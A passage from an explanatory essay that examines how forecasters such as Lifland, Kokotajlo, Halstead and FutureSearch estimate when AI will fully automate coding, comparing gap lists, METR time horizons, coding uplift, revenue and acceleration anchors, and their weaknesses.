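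Lifland's figures also show that adding gaps can give the same result as taking the latest date. His first three gaps, of 18, 3 and 6 months, add up to 27 months, which is also how long the feedback problem would take if AI companies started on it right away and progress on the other two didn't help. The match is partly luck, but it shows that his short feedback gap doesn't mean he thought the problem was easy.

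### Guesses about systems that don't exist

Nobody can observe a system that has crossed the first two gaps but not the third until one exists, and Lifland and Jurkovic accept that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. But leaving a gap out amounts to giving it zero months. Lifland could also have hidden the same guesses in a higher required time horizon, as he did with the ten-year requirement in his other model. He gave the gaps model more weight because it lists them separately.

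Stating the gaps separately also makes mistakes easier to find. The cost and speed gap had some of the best data, since researchers track how fast the price of using AI falls. Lifland estimated that closing it would take 6.9 months. In December 2025 he reported that he had set up the calculation wrongly, by reasoning about speed and cost instead of speed and the number of copies. On his corrected assumptions, a worker who is 30 times as fast is worth 30², or 900, ordinary workers working in parallel, so 30 of these fast workers are worth 27,000 ordinary ones. Gains of that size would take 0.7 years at the rate seen on RE-Bench and 1.9 years at the rate in Epoch AI's price data.

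The midpoint of those two on a logarithmic scale is 14 months, close to FutureSearch's 13.5. But according to Schwarz, FutureSearch's forecasters expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, instead of the fiftyfold that Lifland and Jurkovic took from Epoch AI.

Each gap ends at a milestone that could in principle be tested, and one has already been partly tested. Lifland expected the step to large codebases to take three months. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 11, because they thought changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was different in kind from making smaller changes and might need new training methods and artificial training examples. The port of Bun, whose codebase is about that large, came only months after AI systems began to produce software that would take a person weeks. This favors the shorter estimate, but porting one well-tested program falls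 far short of the wide variety of projects the milestone requires.

### Gaps that nobody listed

A more serious objection is that people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones, as they did with chess and radiology. The gap list comes from the same kind of intuition as the early expectations about those fields. RE-Bench is much closer to the work of a superhuman coder than chess is to general intelligence, so the list probably misses fewer gaps, but it may still miss some.

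The "other gaps" entry allows for gaps the forecasters didn't name. Its milestone is the superhuman coder itself, so it can't be tested separately as the other entries can. Lifland's estimate of 5.5 months is about 15% of the total for his six named gaps, and FutureSearch's 14.7 months is about 25% of its total. Neither figure is based on a record of how much earlier lists missed. If past forecasters had typically missed as much as they listed, Lifland's entry should have been 37 months.

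Schwarz names communication between agents as the most likely unforeseen difficulty. Even when people have chosen the project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to combine the results. This sounds close to the "parallel projects" gap, for which FutureSearch allowed only two months, so perhaps that estimate should have been larger. Forecasters also risk counting a difficulty twice. In Lifland and Jurkovic, the reasons printed for FutureSearch's "other gaps" estimate repeat those for its feedback estimate word for word, and the two entries make up 33 of its 74.6 months.

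Even a complete list of missing capabilities would leave errors elsewhere in the model. In May 2025 Lifland moved the model's median from December 2028 to March 2030 without re-estimating any of the gaps after the first. The largest change, which added eight months, was to assume diminishing returns to research. FutureSearch's version of the model had a median of January 2032. Its forecasters then moved their overall median to November 2033, mainly because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their first priority, none of which a list of missing capabilities would cover.

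### The time horizon as an anchor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the gap list. It ties its milestone, an Automated Coder that can replace a company's whole coding staff, to a time horizon on METR's suite. It then uses METR's trend to find how much *effective compute* corresponds to that horizon. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Finally, the model estimates when the leading company will have that much. This estimate allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development.

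With this anchor, the required horizon has to be raised to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, and METR's data can't show by how much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said in the same post that he was nervous about relying on the horizon so heavily. He didn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, or three and a half years of progress at four months per doubling. The shape of the trend mattered even more. He preferred a curve on which each doubling comes faster than the last. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead and kept his other estimates, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. He also worried that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and time.

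The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), relied partly on a personal impression. It cut Kokotajlo's required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. His median for the Automated Coder moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months. Lifland shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

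A good model can justify both changes, but for different reasons. A high score for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite is evidence about the doubling time. It is evidence for a lower requirement only if the model was also more useful in real work than its score would suggest. The update doesn't separate these two kinds of evidence, so a forecaster who is impressed by the model could easily count the same progress twice.

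### Coding uplift as an anchor

Kokotajlo had already said in December that he would rather extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made it their preferred anchor in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1, the extra speed. If that quantity doubles every T months, the time to the milestone is

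T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's uplift and U* is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and 20 at the milestone. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

Today's value now affects the milestone date much more than the value at the milestone does. The project's full model gives 32 instead of 20 at the milestone, but using 32 would delay the milestone by less than four months. The table shows the effect of changing today's value while keeping the same doubling time and a milestone of 20.

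| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower end of METR's experiment, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| 1.2 | Upper end of METR's experiment | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees, April 2026 | 13 |

METR considers its own figures too low, while employees of an AI company probably overestimate their gains. Lifland and colleagues agree, and Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a judgement about how to balance the two. Forecasters had a fairly good measurement of AI's current time horizon but little idea how long it had to become. For uplift, they have a fairly clear idea of the level required but no good measurement of the current level.

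The doubling time also comes from the Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend of Anthropic's models. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That estimate is still right if employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as the tools get more impressive. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower than the surveys suggest.

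Uplift reflects difficulties that METR's tasks omit. A programmer at an AI company works with that company's code, colleagues and vague requests, and if AI is bad at handling any of these, it saves the programmer less time. So the forecaster doesn't have to estimate a separate overshoot or shortfall for each one. But uplift measures people working with AI, while an Automated Coder has to work without human help.

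That difference matters most near full automation. If AI did half of the coding work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the uplift would be 2. For an uplift of 20, AI would have to do 95% of the work, and for 32, about 97%. The last few percent may well consist of tasks with poor feedback or difficult judgements. If a tenth of the work could not be automated, the uplift could never exceed 10, even though the early trend might look regular.

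Lifland and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their full model, the automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%, so AI always takes over the last task eventually. They think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. That is plausible, but a forecaster still has to estimate how long the last few percent will take. Halstead raises the related possibility that the uplift trend will slow before it reaches the milestone if people can't trust the work of AI systems and trust improves more slowly than technical skill.

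### Revenue as an anchor

The third anchor is the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and colleagues relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this relationship and guess what the leading developer's yearly revenue would be when it first has an Automated Coder.

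In December the AI Futures Project had described a cruder version, which extended the revenue of all leading AI companies until it matched the world economy. Starting from $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August version doesn't use such an extreme endpoint, but nobody knows what revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

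Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, and because customers pay for work they find useful, it reflects reliability and cost as well as skill. But it also reflects many things unrelated to coding at an AI company. It can rise because customers outside software adopt AI or because the company shifts computers from research to serving customers, and it can fall because a competitor cuts prices. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would earn no revenue from it at the time when that model mattered most for the milestone.

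### What agreement between the anchors is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs before working out the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The three dates are less independent than they seem. One person chose all the inputs, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will find values that lead to that date more natural, even without doing the arithmetic. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values. The anchors also share a projection of computing power and algorithms, so an error there would move all three dates together.

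The project's fourth method compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. The project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at the 65% pace and in mid-2027 at the 75% pace. This method uses many kinds of evidence, but it assumes that the scenario has the right steps in the right order. If the scenario underestimated the difficulty of a late step, measuring progress on the early steps would not reveal the error.

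Forecasters still need something like the "other gaps" entry after changing the anchor. Lifland still pushes his dates later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a shortage of training data. He did the same in 2025, when his overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and the gaps model's was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

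### A new anchor in November 2026

Three months later the project revised its dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, or 2 to the power of 0.8 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that level five months later.

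The project's forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By the project's definition, it must also be able to do all the coding, so an Automated Coder would have to arrive no later than this system.

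This anchor is broader than coding uplift because it includes the choice of experiments and everything else that affects how fast a company's AI improves. AI that produces a lot of code but little useful research wouldn't raise it much. But it is a single estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be between 1.2 and 2.4 times. The share is also a guess, because Anthropic's progress depends on its computers, its staff and how well its recent ideas happened to work. If AI accounted for half of a twofold acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.4 times.
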